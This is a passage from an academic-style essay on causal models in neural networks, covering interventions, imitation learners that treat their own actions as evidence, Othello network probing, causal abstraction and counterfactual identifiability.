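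Sofia's rule, which seems sensible, is that an action counts as an intervention on B if it gives B the intended distribution, leaves unchanged how every other variable depends on its direct causes, and creates no new dependencies. This applies the mathematical definition of an intervention to the world. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention. Under this rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations therefore passes every experimental test. Counterfactuals were already known to be hard to test, but this problem affects interventions, the second rung of the causal ladder, which experiments are supposed to be able to test.

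One might hope to find a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues list requirements that a rule should meet, four of which cause the trouble:

1. If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
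4. An action that creates dependencies the graph doesn't allow doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four is equivalent to Sofia's. Suppose an action counts as do(B = 5). It can't have created any forbidden dependencies, so some intervention in the model, perhaps one that changes every variable at once, predicts its results exactly. The action therefore counts as that intervention too, and adding that intervention to the modeller's list doesn't stop the action from counting as do(B = 5). Since no action can count as two interventions with different predictions, do(B = 5) must also predict the action's results exactly.

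### Rules that let an experiment refute a model

To be able to find out that a model is wrong, a modeller has to give up at least one of these requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five ways to do so, and none is entirely satisfactory.

One rule counts an action as do(B = 5) if it sets B to 5, even if it also disturbs something else. Omar's second attempt then counts, and it refutes Sofia's model even if A does cause B. This rule can also favour the wrong direction of causation. Suppose X raises the chance of Y from 40% to 60%, but the only available ways of setting Y also affect X. Switching Y on makes X true 60% of the time, and switching it off makes X true 40% of the time. Setting X to either value happens to leave Y true half the time. A model in which Y causes X predicts all of these results, and the true model doesn't. An agent with only these actions would do better with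 the false model. A defender of the functional account can still call that model false, because a complete description also covers actions the agent can't take, but the defender then needs an independent way to say which of those actions intervene on Y alone.

Under another rule, an action counts as an intervention only if it cuts a variable off from all its causes, and the other variables count as untouched as long as they still depend on their own causes. Under both rules, experiments can refute a model that has the wrong variables. In one example, each unit of LDL cholesterol adds two units to a measure of heart disease, and each unit of HDL cholesterol subtracts one. A simpler model contains only total cholesterol, and in the records each extra unit of the total goes with half a unit more disease. Raising LDL by one unit raises the total by one unit and disease by two, which refutes the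 simpler model. Under Sofia's rule, defenders of the simpler model could answer that the treatment must have affected heart disease separately. They would accept only a treatment that raised LDL and HDL by half a unit each, because that adds 2 × ½ − ½ = ½ unit of disease, as their model predicts.

Reversing the arrow doesn't make the simpler model correct. Under the rule that counted Omar's second attempt as an intervention, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is correct for interventions on both. The same problem could arise with a network's learned variables, such as the block network's single number for volume and mass.

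A more intuitive rule counts only the simplest action that brings about the change. If somebody wants to know what smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would do to their heart, a study whose participants also took up rigorous exercise doesn't help, because there are simpler ways to take up smoking. But "simplest" can be ambiguous. Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, positions 4, 5 and 6 are on the right, and only 1, 3 and 5 win. Among people who choose at random, those on the left win two times out of three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick any position there at random, then a model in which going left gives a two-thirds chance of winning is correct. If it is to walk to the nearest position there, which is position 2, then going left always loses and the model is false.

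Of the other two rules, one lets the verdict depend on which interventions the modeller has listed, and the other permits actions that create new dependencies. Under the second rule, experiments can refute some models, but only those whose graphs leave out a possible arrow.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful science relies on background knowledge and conventions, often unstated, about which procedures count as interventions. A doctor knows what a drug trial should look like, for example, but nobody has comparable conventions for variables that a network has invented. Jørgensen and colleagues also mention language models that propose experiments for a human scientist to carry out. If such a model used Sofia's rule to judge the scientist's reports, it could dismiss every failed prediction as the result of a badly performed experiment.

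The functional account has a partial answer for systems that act. When a robot's planner selects do(X = x), a particular motor command follows, and the command is the same whether or not the results match the prediction. The system's use of its model therefore provides a non-circular rule for what counts as an intervention. But under this rule, the model has to be right about everything the command causes. If a hospital network selects do(drug = 1) and half the patients never collect their prescriptions, its predictions will fail even if it has the drug's effect on the body right.

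Interventions inside a network are easier to identify. A researcher can set a neuron's activity directly, and because the network is a program with a known structure, there is no real dispute about whether they have done so. Jørgensen and colleagues regard this case as an exception. Most work on causal abstraction explains an intervention on a simple model as an intervention on a more detailed one, which leaves open what counts as an intervention on the detailed model.

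### When a choice can stand in for an intervention

Johnston, Ong and Williamson's *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (*Journal of Causal Inference*, 2025) starts from the choice a person faces instead of from a causal model. Its example is an author deciding whether to write science fiction or romance. A causal model learned from data on other books implies that romance would sell better. But in those data, a book's genre is the bookseller's classification, whereas the author can only decide to try to write a romance, and may be bad at it. The author could also deliberately write obvious science fiction that the bookseller's algorithm mislabels as romance. That would set the genre variable, but it would be unreasonable to expect the model to predict the book's sales.

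Johnston and colleagues represent each option by a probability distribution over its consequences, and don't assign probabilities to the options themselves. To justify treating a choice as an intervention, it would be enough to assume that sales respond to genre in the same way in the past data and in the author's own case, whatever the author does. But they prove that this assumption amounts to treating a large enough body of past data as interchangeable with the results of experiments. In the hospital example, that would mean accepting the doctors' records in place of a trial.

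Their alternative is an assumption they call precedent. Under this assumption, everything the decision maker could do has been done before in every circumstance that might apply, and the consequences are somewhere in the data, though nobody knows which records match which action and circumstances. Precedent has to be combined with the principle that causal mechanisms are independent, which roughly means that no mechanism is tuned to match another, and with a conditional independence observed in the data. Together, these justify treating the choice as an intervention on a particular observed variable. If the hidden circumstances still made a difference, the observed independence would be a coincidence that independent mechanisms almost never produce.

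In the hospital's records, precedent is plausible, since doctors have both given the drug to every kind of patient and withheld it from every kind. But the extra conditions aren't all met, because among the drug, hypertension and survival, no two are independent given the third. The result of Johnston and colleagues therefore correctly doesn't justify treating prescription of the drug as an intervention with a 74% survival rate.

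### Treating one's own guess as evidence

A network can also mispredict the results of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A network trained to predict recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. The network then has to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and, conditioning on that choice as it did on the expert's, predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

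The mistake does more damage when the network has to learn from experience. Suppose there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A network imitating the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If θ is the best machine, a is the machine played and o is the outcome, ordinary conditioning gives

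P(θ ∣ a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a ∣ θ) × P(o ∣ θ, a)

For machine 3 the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and for each of the others it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. After a loss, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 0.03/0.09, or 33%. The middle factor causes this rise because it counts the choice of machine 3 as evidence that machine 3 is the best. That would be correct if the expert had chosen it, but the network chose it without any information about which machine was best. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the middle factor, and the probability falls to 8%. Further losses widen the gap between the two results.

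| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability it is the best, own choices as evidence | Probability it is the best, own choices as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with 20 plays per run. With ordinary conditioning, the imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run.

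The hospital's 0.74 comes from the same arithmetic. If a network imitates the doctors by prescribing the drug to a patient it has no information about, and then conditions on the prescription, the probability that the patient is resistant jumps from 25% to 74%. So does the predicted chance of survival, although the network's choice provides no information about the patient.

The remedy depends on knowing the causal order. If opening a box *caused* the prize to appear in it, the network would be right to expect the prize. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a network to distinguish its own actions from observations. During training, the network takes an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done at that point. The network is penalized according to the probability it gave the expert's action, but what happens next depends on the network's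 own action. The network therefore never learns to treat its own choices as evidence about the hidden fact. For observations, ordinary training on what happened is enough.

This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the network does. Recordings are not enough, because once the network departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help, since the hidden fact may have been different in that one. Adding more recordings doesn't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues considered open in 2021.

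Language models can have the same problem because they condition on their own earlier words as well as the user's. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that there are tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The effect should be small when the user's words already contain the information the model needs. It should also be smaller in standard reinforcement learning, which doesn't treat the agent's actions as random variables to draw inferences from. But if a model's output ends up in its successor's training text, the successor may learn the mistake as though it were independent evidence.

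### Can ordinary probabilities express interventions?

For practical purposes, Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol the network receives and the same symbol when the network produces it as two different symbols. A model with enough symbols distinguished in this way might not need the do-operator. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni defends a similar general claim in *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models* (2025), a talk at the University of Pittsburgh. Mohseni argues that statements about interventions within structural causal models reduce to ordinary probability statements, contrary to Pearl and to Bareinboim and colleagues.

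Pearl gives his reasons in a 2001 essay, *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*. A probability distribution describes a world under fixed conditions and does not determine how it would change if those conditions changed. Pearl compares it to an exact description of an object's shape, which is enough to work out how the object looks from any angle but not what happens when someone squeezes it. He adds that people who start with different opinions about an ordinary statistical quantity will usually come to agree as data accumulate, but disagreements about causes can persist no matter how much non-experimental data there is.

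His best example is a switch that turns on light Z and, a split second later, light Y. In one version the switch operates both lights directly. In the other it operates only Z, and Z turns on Y. The probabilities and timing are the same in both versions, but interfering with Z affects Y only in the second. The example counts against the view that causation can be found in the probabilities of the switch and the lights alone.

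A reduction can avoid this objection by adding variables. In the hospital, we can describe each patient by whether their doctor gives them the drug, whether they would survive with it, and whether they would survive without it. This makes eight kinds of patient, and an ordinary probability distribution gives the share of each kind. The probability of survival under do(drug = 1) is the share of all patients who would survive with the drug, which is 25%. Among patients whose doctors prescribed the drug, that share is 74%, the figure in the records. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) uses a general version of this construction, in which a complete description of a case lists the value of every variable under every possible intervention. This turns the question of whether a set of causal claims is consistent into a question about ordinary probabilities.

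A reduction like this is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns what the probabilities of *observed* variables determine. Nobody observes how the same patient fares both with and without the drug. In the two-light example, the richer distribution would include what happens to Y when somebody interferes with Z, so it would differ between the two circuits.

Pearl had already granted that one could "easily translate" a causal graph into probabilities of this kind, but he objected that people find the results hard to judge. To say that symptoms don't cause a disease, for instance, one has to say that the disease would be equally probable whether the symptoms had been absent or present. This is a good reason for scientists to draw graphs, but it gives little reason to think that a network must represent causes in some other form, since a network's probabilities don't have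 to be easy for people to assess. A more serious objection is that "would survive with the drug" is already a causal description. The reduction then still relies on causal concepts, even though it needs no special causal operator, much as one would expect from Leong's circularity.

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber proposes that to intervene is to condition on X = x *and* on the background variables, and then to average over the background variables using their original probabilities. If resistance is the only background variable that matters, everyone who is resistant survives with the drug and nobody else does, so the probability of survival under the intervention is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. Ordinary conditioning instead uses the altered weights 0.74 and 0.26. Huber says that this proposal requires no causal assumption beyond the division of variables into those determined outside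 the model and those determined inside it.

That division is itself a substantial causal assumption. Another difficulty is that, in a full structural causal model, the background variables also determine whether each doctor prescribes. If a patient's background means the doctor would withhold the drug, the probability of having that background and taking the drug is zero, so conditional probability as usually defined is undefined. These are exactly the patients whose treatment the intervention would change. Huber acknowledges that conditional probabilities can be undefined and notes that one can always consult the causal model, but doing so gives up much of what the reduction was supposed to achieve.

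Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, show that a richer space can leave the probability of a counterfactual unclear. A causal Bayesian network has a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, instead of an equation with a background term. In such a network, "this patient died untreated but would have lived with the drug" doesn't correspond to any event, so it has no obvious probability. Pearl's three steps don't give it one, because there may be no background term from which to infer what was special about this patient. Galhotra and Halpern credit Sander Beckers with showing that the steps fail in such networks, and give their own example, in which the steps assign X = 1 a probability of ½ even given that X = 1.

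Galhotra and Halpern obtain a unique answer by assuming that a variable's outcomes under different settings of its causes are independent of one another. If a trial finds 50% survival with and without a drug, the assumption implies that a patient who died untreated had a 50% chance of surviving with it. The correct figure is 0% if the drug has no effect and 100% if it reverses every patient's outcome. They say the assumption is inappropriate when a latent variable affects the outcome under both settings, as a patient's constitution would here. When the assumption is appropriate, some counterfactual probabilities can be estimated without an experiment.

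Mohseni also offers a representation theorem modelled on one by Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that if someone regards the order of a series of coin tosses as irrelevant, their beliefs have the same form as beliefs about a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, so a symmetry in beliefs can replace an objective chance. *Do Finetti* (2024) proves a related causal result, that data from several environments can identify both the causal graph and the effects of interventions without any prior assumptions about the graph. But the proof assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant in de Finetti's sense and that the causal mechanisms are independent, and the second assumption is itself about causes.

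*Position* (2025) argues that probabilistic modelling is sufficient for causal inference if one follows the rule "Always write down the probability of everything." In the hospital example, "everything" would have to include who chose the treatment. A model with that variable can assign a 74% chance of survival to patients whose doctors chose the drug and 25% to patients who got it because the network prescribed it to everybody. Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, and on the functional account a network that used them correctly would represent the drug's effect just as well as a network with a do-operator. But doctors chose the treatment in every record the network learned from, so the 25% has to come from a trial or from an assumption about what stays the same when the network chooses instead.

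## Reading a causal model out of a network's internals

If the hospital network uses its 0.74 as the effect of the drug rather than a fact about past patients, that should make some difference inside the network, and researchers can look for that difference. They can copy or overwrite any number in a network while it runs, which nobody can do with a brain. But the numbers are not labelled, and even a small transformer produces hundreds of them per layer for every symbol it reads. Often no single number corresponds to anything recognisable.

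Researchers usually start by training a probe to read a variable, such as whether a patient has hypertension, from the network's activity. They then change the activity until the probe reads a different value, and check whether the network's output changes as it should if the variable really had that value. Butkus and Kriegeskorte used this method on an arrow in one of their artificial causal models, but the classic example is a network that plays Othello.

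### The board inside an Othello network

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no board or rules. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another network, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, still ranked an illegal move first only 0.02% of the time.

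Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more powerful probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't make that switch. A linear probe trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" got 99.6% of squares right.

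Li and colleagues turned a white disc black inside the network by adjusting the activity in one layer until the probe read black, then doing the same in each later layer. Editing a single layer worked less well because later layers also draw on the unedited record of earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues did equally well by just adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity in each layer. Both teams compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

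| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The boards that no legal game can reach are the hardest test, because the network can't have met them in training.

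### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who gave the example of the robot vacuum cleaner, define a world model by comparing two routes from the world to a simplified description of it. In Othello, one route is to look at the actual board and note which squares are mine, yours or empty. Call this φ₁. The other route goes through the network. A function α records the game as a list of moves, f₁ is the part of the network that turns the list into activity at some layer, and g is the probe that reads a board from that activity. The network contains a world model if the two routes give the same result:

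φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The right-hand side applies α first, then f₁, then g. In practice the two sides only have to agree closely. φ₁ and g also have to be simple, because a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the list of moves by itself, and would then find a board in any network that passed the list along.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. A map of the world inside a language model may not meet this definition, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some social and geographical facts. In Othello, a square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so a linear function of the moves can identify the occupied squares. The network's record of which squares are empty therefore isn't learned in this sense, but its record of the pieces' colours seems to be.

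A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could compute it from the network's output. Otherwise, the task itself would have forced the network to contain it. For example, a network trained to rate how pleased a reviewer is must contain that rating.

A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked how pleased the reviewer was, and researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by holding that neuron at different values. A successful probe can't show that a world model is causal, because later layers might not use the information the probe reads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a world model that determines everything a chatbot writes. They expect general-purpose systems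 to have at most local world models, which operate only for certain kinds of input.

The definition leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could meet every condition without containing any information about what a move does to the board. In Othello, however, a move is legal only if it would turn over at least one disc, so a network that picks out legal moves has some information about the effects of moves nobody has made, though it need not have worked out the resulting boards. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear record of which discs the latest move had turned over, but this covers only a move that has already happened. Subtracting that record for one disc mostly changed the predictions as expected, reducing the errors from 1.69 per board to 0.49.

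Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game in the network's activity. Their probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and identified whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing or was out of turn. They didn't test whether editing the activity changed the network's output, so the network may not use these distinctions.

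### Local rules of thumb

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the Othello network as an example of a hidden internal model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the board is much better than the evidence for general rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite a neuron from earlier work that follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule covers a single line, whereas a programmer would write one rule about trapped lines and apply it everywhere. It also ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

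Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the layers that matter most for choosing legal moves. They then silenced the neurons that respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move to a certain square legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability by at least 99% in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their descriptions imply. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

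The network also seems to take shortcuts late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal, and a rough check of what surrounds each one could be enough. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors per board, so the network was still using that board.

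The rules of thumb are therefore compatible with a real internal board. Some help to build it, and others read from it. But they limit what the network has learned about how the game works. Othello has one mechanism that works the same way along every line, while the network seems to have many separate mechanisms. A gap in its training could leave it wrong about one line and right about the others.

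A network's internal representation of the board can also be less accurate when it is trained on different games. According to Cao and colleagues, the team that tested the taxi network found that an Othello network trained on championship games would accept a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. This is consistent with the earlier probes, which misclassified at least 9.4% of squares on a network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games.

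### A cause of the output and a cause in the world

A successful edit shows that an internal state causes the network's output, but not that the state represents a cause of whatever the output is about.

Suppose the hospital network predicts survival from whether a patient took the drug and whether they have hypertension. In the records, every treated patient with hypertension survived, but fewer than 2% of treated patients without it did. If researchers take a treated patient with hypertension and switch the network's internal state to "no hypertension", the predicted chance of survival should fall from 100% to under 2%. That drop would show that the state is a cause inside the network. But hypertension is only a sign of resistance, so if a doctor lowered this patient's blood pressure with another medicine, the patient would be as resistant as before and would still survive.

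*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The hospital network's state meets all three conditions for representing hypertension, none of which requires hypertension to affect survival.

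The two claims are easy to confuse in the Othello experiments because both are true. The colours of the discs determine which moves are legal, so turning over a disc on a real board would change the legal moves, just as editing the network's internal representation of a disc changes the network's predictions.

A network that makes diagnoses will often compute in the reverse of the causal order. It receives the symptoms and works out the disease, so editing its internal state for a symptom changes its state for the disease, even though relieving a real symptom wouldn't cure the disease. To find out whether such a network represents the real causal direction, researchers would have to compare its predictions for patients whose blood pressure is naturally normal with those for patients whose blood pressure a doctor has lowered. If the predictions differed as the real causal direction implies,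 researchers could look for the internal states responsible.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the test from single variables to a whole model. It requires that every intervention on a simple model have a counterpart in the network with the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain it with a task from psychology, which is to say whether two pairs of symbols are alike in that the symbols match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is yes for a pair of stars and a pair of moons, and also for a star with a moon and a sun with a cloud. The answer is no for a pair of stars and a sun with a cloud.

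An obvious algorithm for this task has two internal variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ records whether the second pair matches. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network built by hand to do this. Two of its neurons receive the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace a negative result with zero. Both neurons are zero if the symbols match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. B₁ therefore corresponds to whether the two neurons are equal.

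To test this, researchers run the network on an input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't, so the correct answer is no. They then run it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, and copy the activity of the two neurons from that run into the first run. If the neurons play the role of B₁, the network should act as though neither pair matched, and answer yes. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and report how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

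In a network trained on this task, Geiger and others could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂. They did find the variables after rotating the activity, which means treating weighted combinations of neurons as the network's parts.

But if rotations are acceptable, researchers have to decide which other translations are. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four symbols. Another component checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses the result. Under a suitable translation, even this circuit counts as running the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, but "setting B₁" then involves replacing the component that produces the answer.

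### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the translation, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs, as one could list all finite strings of text.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
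3. In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answers.

Since no layer loses information, different inputs produce different activity in each layer. A complicated enough translation can therefore identify the input from a layer's activity and assign the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the translation has to convert the new combination of values back into activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the assumption about outputs guarantees that such activity exists. This procedure works regardless of how the network actually reached its answers.

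The assumptions aren't very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost certainly lose no information at the start of training, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that some networks can't produce every output, but language models seem able to in practice.

A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the paper also reports experiments. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the translation to make swaps in the network give the algorithm's answers. On the task with two pairs, linear translations worked well in the early layers of a trained network and worse in the third. More powerful, non-linear translations matched the algorithm nearly perfectly in every layer, removing the difference that had seemed to show where the network stores B₁ and B₂. Even for a network with random weights, the swaps gave the algorithm's answer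 more than 80% of the time.

The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear translation with eight layers matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

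An untrained model can't complete the sentences, so the swaps must have succeeded because of the translation. The translation was trained on the algorithm's answers and only needed the model's activity to still contain the names. According to the theorem, a similar translation exists for any network, so successful swaps alone don't prove that a network runs a certain algorithm.

With an unrestricted translation, researchers can decide what counts as setting one of the algorithm's variables by checking whether the results fit the algorithm. The same freedom made Sofia's model impossible to refute.

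### Limits on the translation

The most common response is to allow only linear translations, which are usually too weak to solve the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations of language models improved roughly as the models got better at the task. But the translations sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task too. The restriction also assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables that way. Linear probes can also fail because researchers look for the wrong variable, as the Othello probes did at first when researchers looked for black and white. A failed linear search is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

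A better check is to try the translation on cases unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' translation worked well on ordinary test data, which contained new examples of the same kind as its training data, but failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think this kind of generalisation explains why some matches seem genuine and others don't. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces because she checks each pair for a match, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up or down. They cite a study in which variables found by linear methods helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. We have no reason to expect correct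 predictions of this kind from a translation that merely exploits serial numbers.

One could also prefer simple translations and simple algorithms, which is sensible because a learning system that has to generalise may well find a compact method. But Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers who work with probes had the same debate years earlier and didn't settle it.

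Even strict tests can leave several candidates tied. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post, reports an experiment on a toy network in which the candidates were parts of the network itself. The researchers swapped each candidate between two runs and checked whether the behaviour moved with it or stayed with the rest of the network. One group of neurons did best overall, but several versions of it with different connections between the same neurons got identical scores. The post suggests that tests based on activity may be unable to tell these versions apart.

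Geiger, Harding and Icard are open to a more permissive view. On the interventionist account of explanation, an explanation should show how to control something, and every successful translation does that, however strange it is. They are therefore inclined to count even the circuit with the unused component as an implementation of the algorithm, if the aim is only to explain its behaviour on one narrowly defined task. That seems too generous. An engineer who has to replace the part that computes the answer in order to "set" a variable is building a different circuit and learns little about the original.

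### Whether edits presuppose a causal model

Richens and colleagues have a different objection to tests that edit a network's internals. In these tests, researchers conclude that a network has a world model if its behaviour changes consistently when they edit the supposed model. Richens and colleagues think that assuming such consistency means assuming that the network acts well under interventions. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, anything that acts well under enough interventions must have learned a causal model, so they think the argument risks being circular.

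This objection would be good if researchers had assumed the consistency, but they measured it in the Othello experiments. The edits could have scrambled the network's predictions or left them unchanged, at about 2.7 errors per board. The theorem also concerns interventions on a network's environment, not edits to its activity. The objection is stronger against distributed alignment search, which adjusts the translation until the edits have consistent effects. Researchers who use this method produce some of the consistency themselves, as the results with untrained models show.

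Richens and colleagues also point out that when people choose the variables and train a probe to find them, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Their method avoids this problem by using only the agent's choices, but for the same reason it can't show what the agent represents.

### When no separate variables turn up

Suppose researchers find nothing in the hospital network that passes these tests. No simple probe reads resistance from its activity, and no simple translation matches it to a causal model. Yet after further training on randomised trials, the network gives correct answers about every intervention anyone has tried. On Shea's view, which requires internal states whose relations mirror those in the world, it would have no explicit representation of the drug's effect. On the functional account, the network as a whole can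 still represent that effect, just as the grill controller with 800 rows represents the flame as a cause of cooking, because it supports the same conclusions whether or not anyone can find the parts responsible.

A defender who also wants to talk about representations inside the network can borrow an idea from Geiger, Harding and Icard. In the circuit with the unused component, a certain operation makes the circuit act as though the first pair didn't match, even though no group of parts stands for B₁. They suggest treating the operation as what carries the content. If the operation doesn't change how the circuit handles a given input, the circuit was in effect already representing a mismatch.

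However, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that every rival algorithm has operations of this sort. If all of them count, a network that solves a task represents the intermediate steps of every possible solution to it. A defender should therefore count only operations that also help predict what the network does elsewhere, for example with new kinds of patient or after further training. This restriction fits the functional account well, because that account's complete description already includes such behaviour. If two algorithms still agree on all such behaviour, the defender can say that there is no fact about which one the network runs.

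That answer has a practical drawback. If patients start to die, the hospital can use the functional account to conclude that the network is wrong about the drug, but not to find which part to repair. A complete description of what a network does would also cover far more situations than anyone can test, and researchers look inside largely to predict what it will do in the untested ones. To do that with a causal model, they must first choose its variables, and *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* notes that in language models the meaningful units are unknown and spread across many neurons. So a defender of the functional account could be right that the network's behaviour determines which causes it represents, and still have no way to find out which ones they are.

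## When the causes in the world are hidden from the learner

Even if researchers could read every variable inside a network, they might not be able to tell which causal model it contained. Two causal models can predict the same results for every observation and experiment but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

### Two coins

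X and U are fair coins that land 0 or 1 independently of each other. Nobody can see U, but everybody can see X and a third variable, Y. Here are two models of how Y gets its value:

- Model A: Y = U.
- Model B: Y is 1 if X and U differ, and 0 if they match.

In both models, the four combinations of X and Y are equally common. If an experimenter sets X, Y still equals 1 in half of cases, and setting Y does not change X. So no observation of X and Y, and no experiment on them, favours one model over the other.

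Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 1, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 0. In model A, U must have been 1, so Y would still have been 1. In model B, Y is 1 only when X and U differ, so U must have been 0. If X had also been 0, Y would have been 0. The inert drug is an example of model A and the outcome-reversing drug is an example of model B, with Y representing the patient's survival.

There are also models in between, in which the drug reverses the outcome for only some patients. Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, sets out how far experiments can narrow the possibilities. Let r₀ be the share of patients who recover without a drug, r₁ the share who recover with it, and c the share who would recover either way. A randomised trial measures r₀ and r₁, but it only limits c to a range:

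max(0, r₀ + r₁ − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(r₀, r₁)

Among the treated patients who recovered, the fraction who would not have recovered without the drug is (r₁ − c)/r₁. With the coins, r₀ and r₁ are both ½, so c can be anything from 0 to ½ and the fraction can be anything from 0 to 1.

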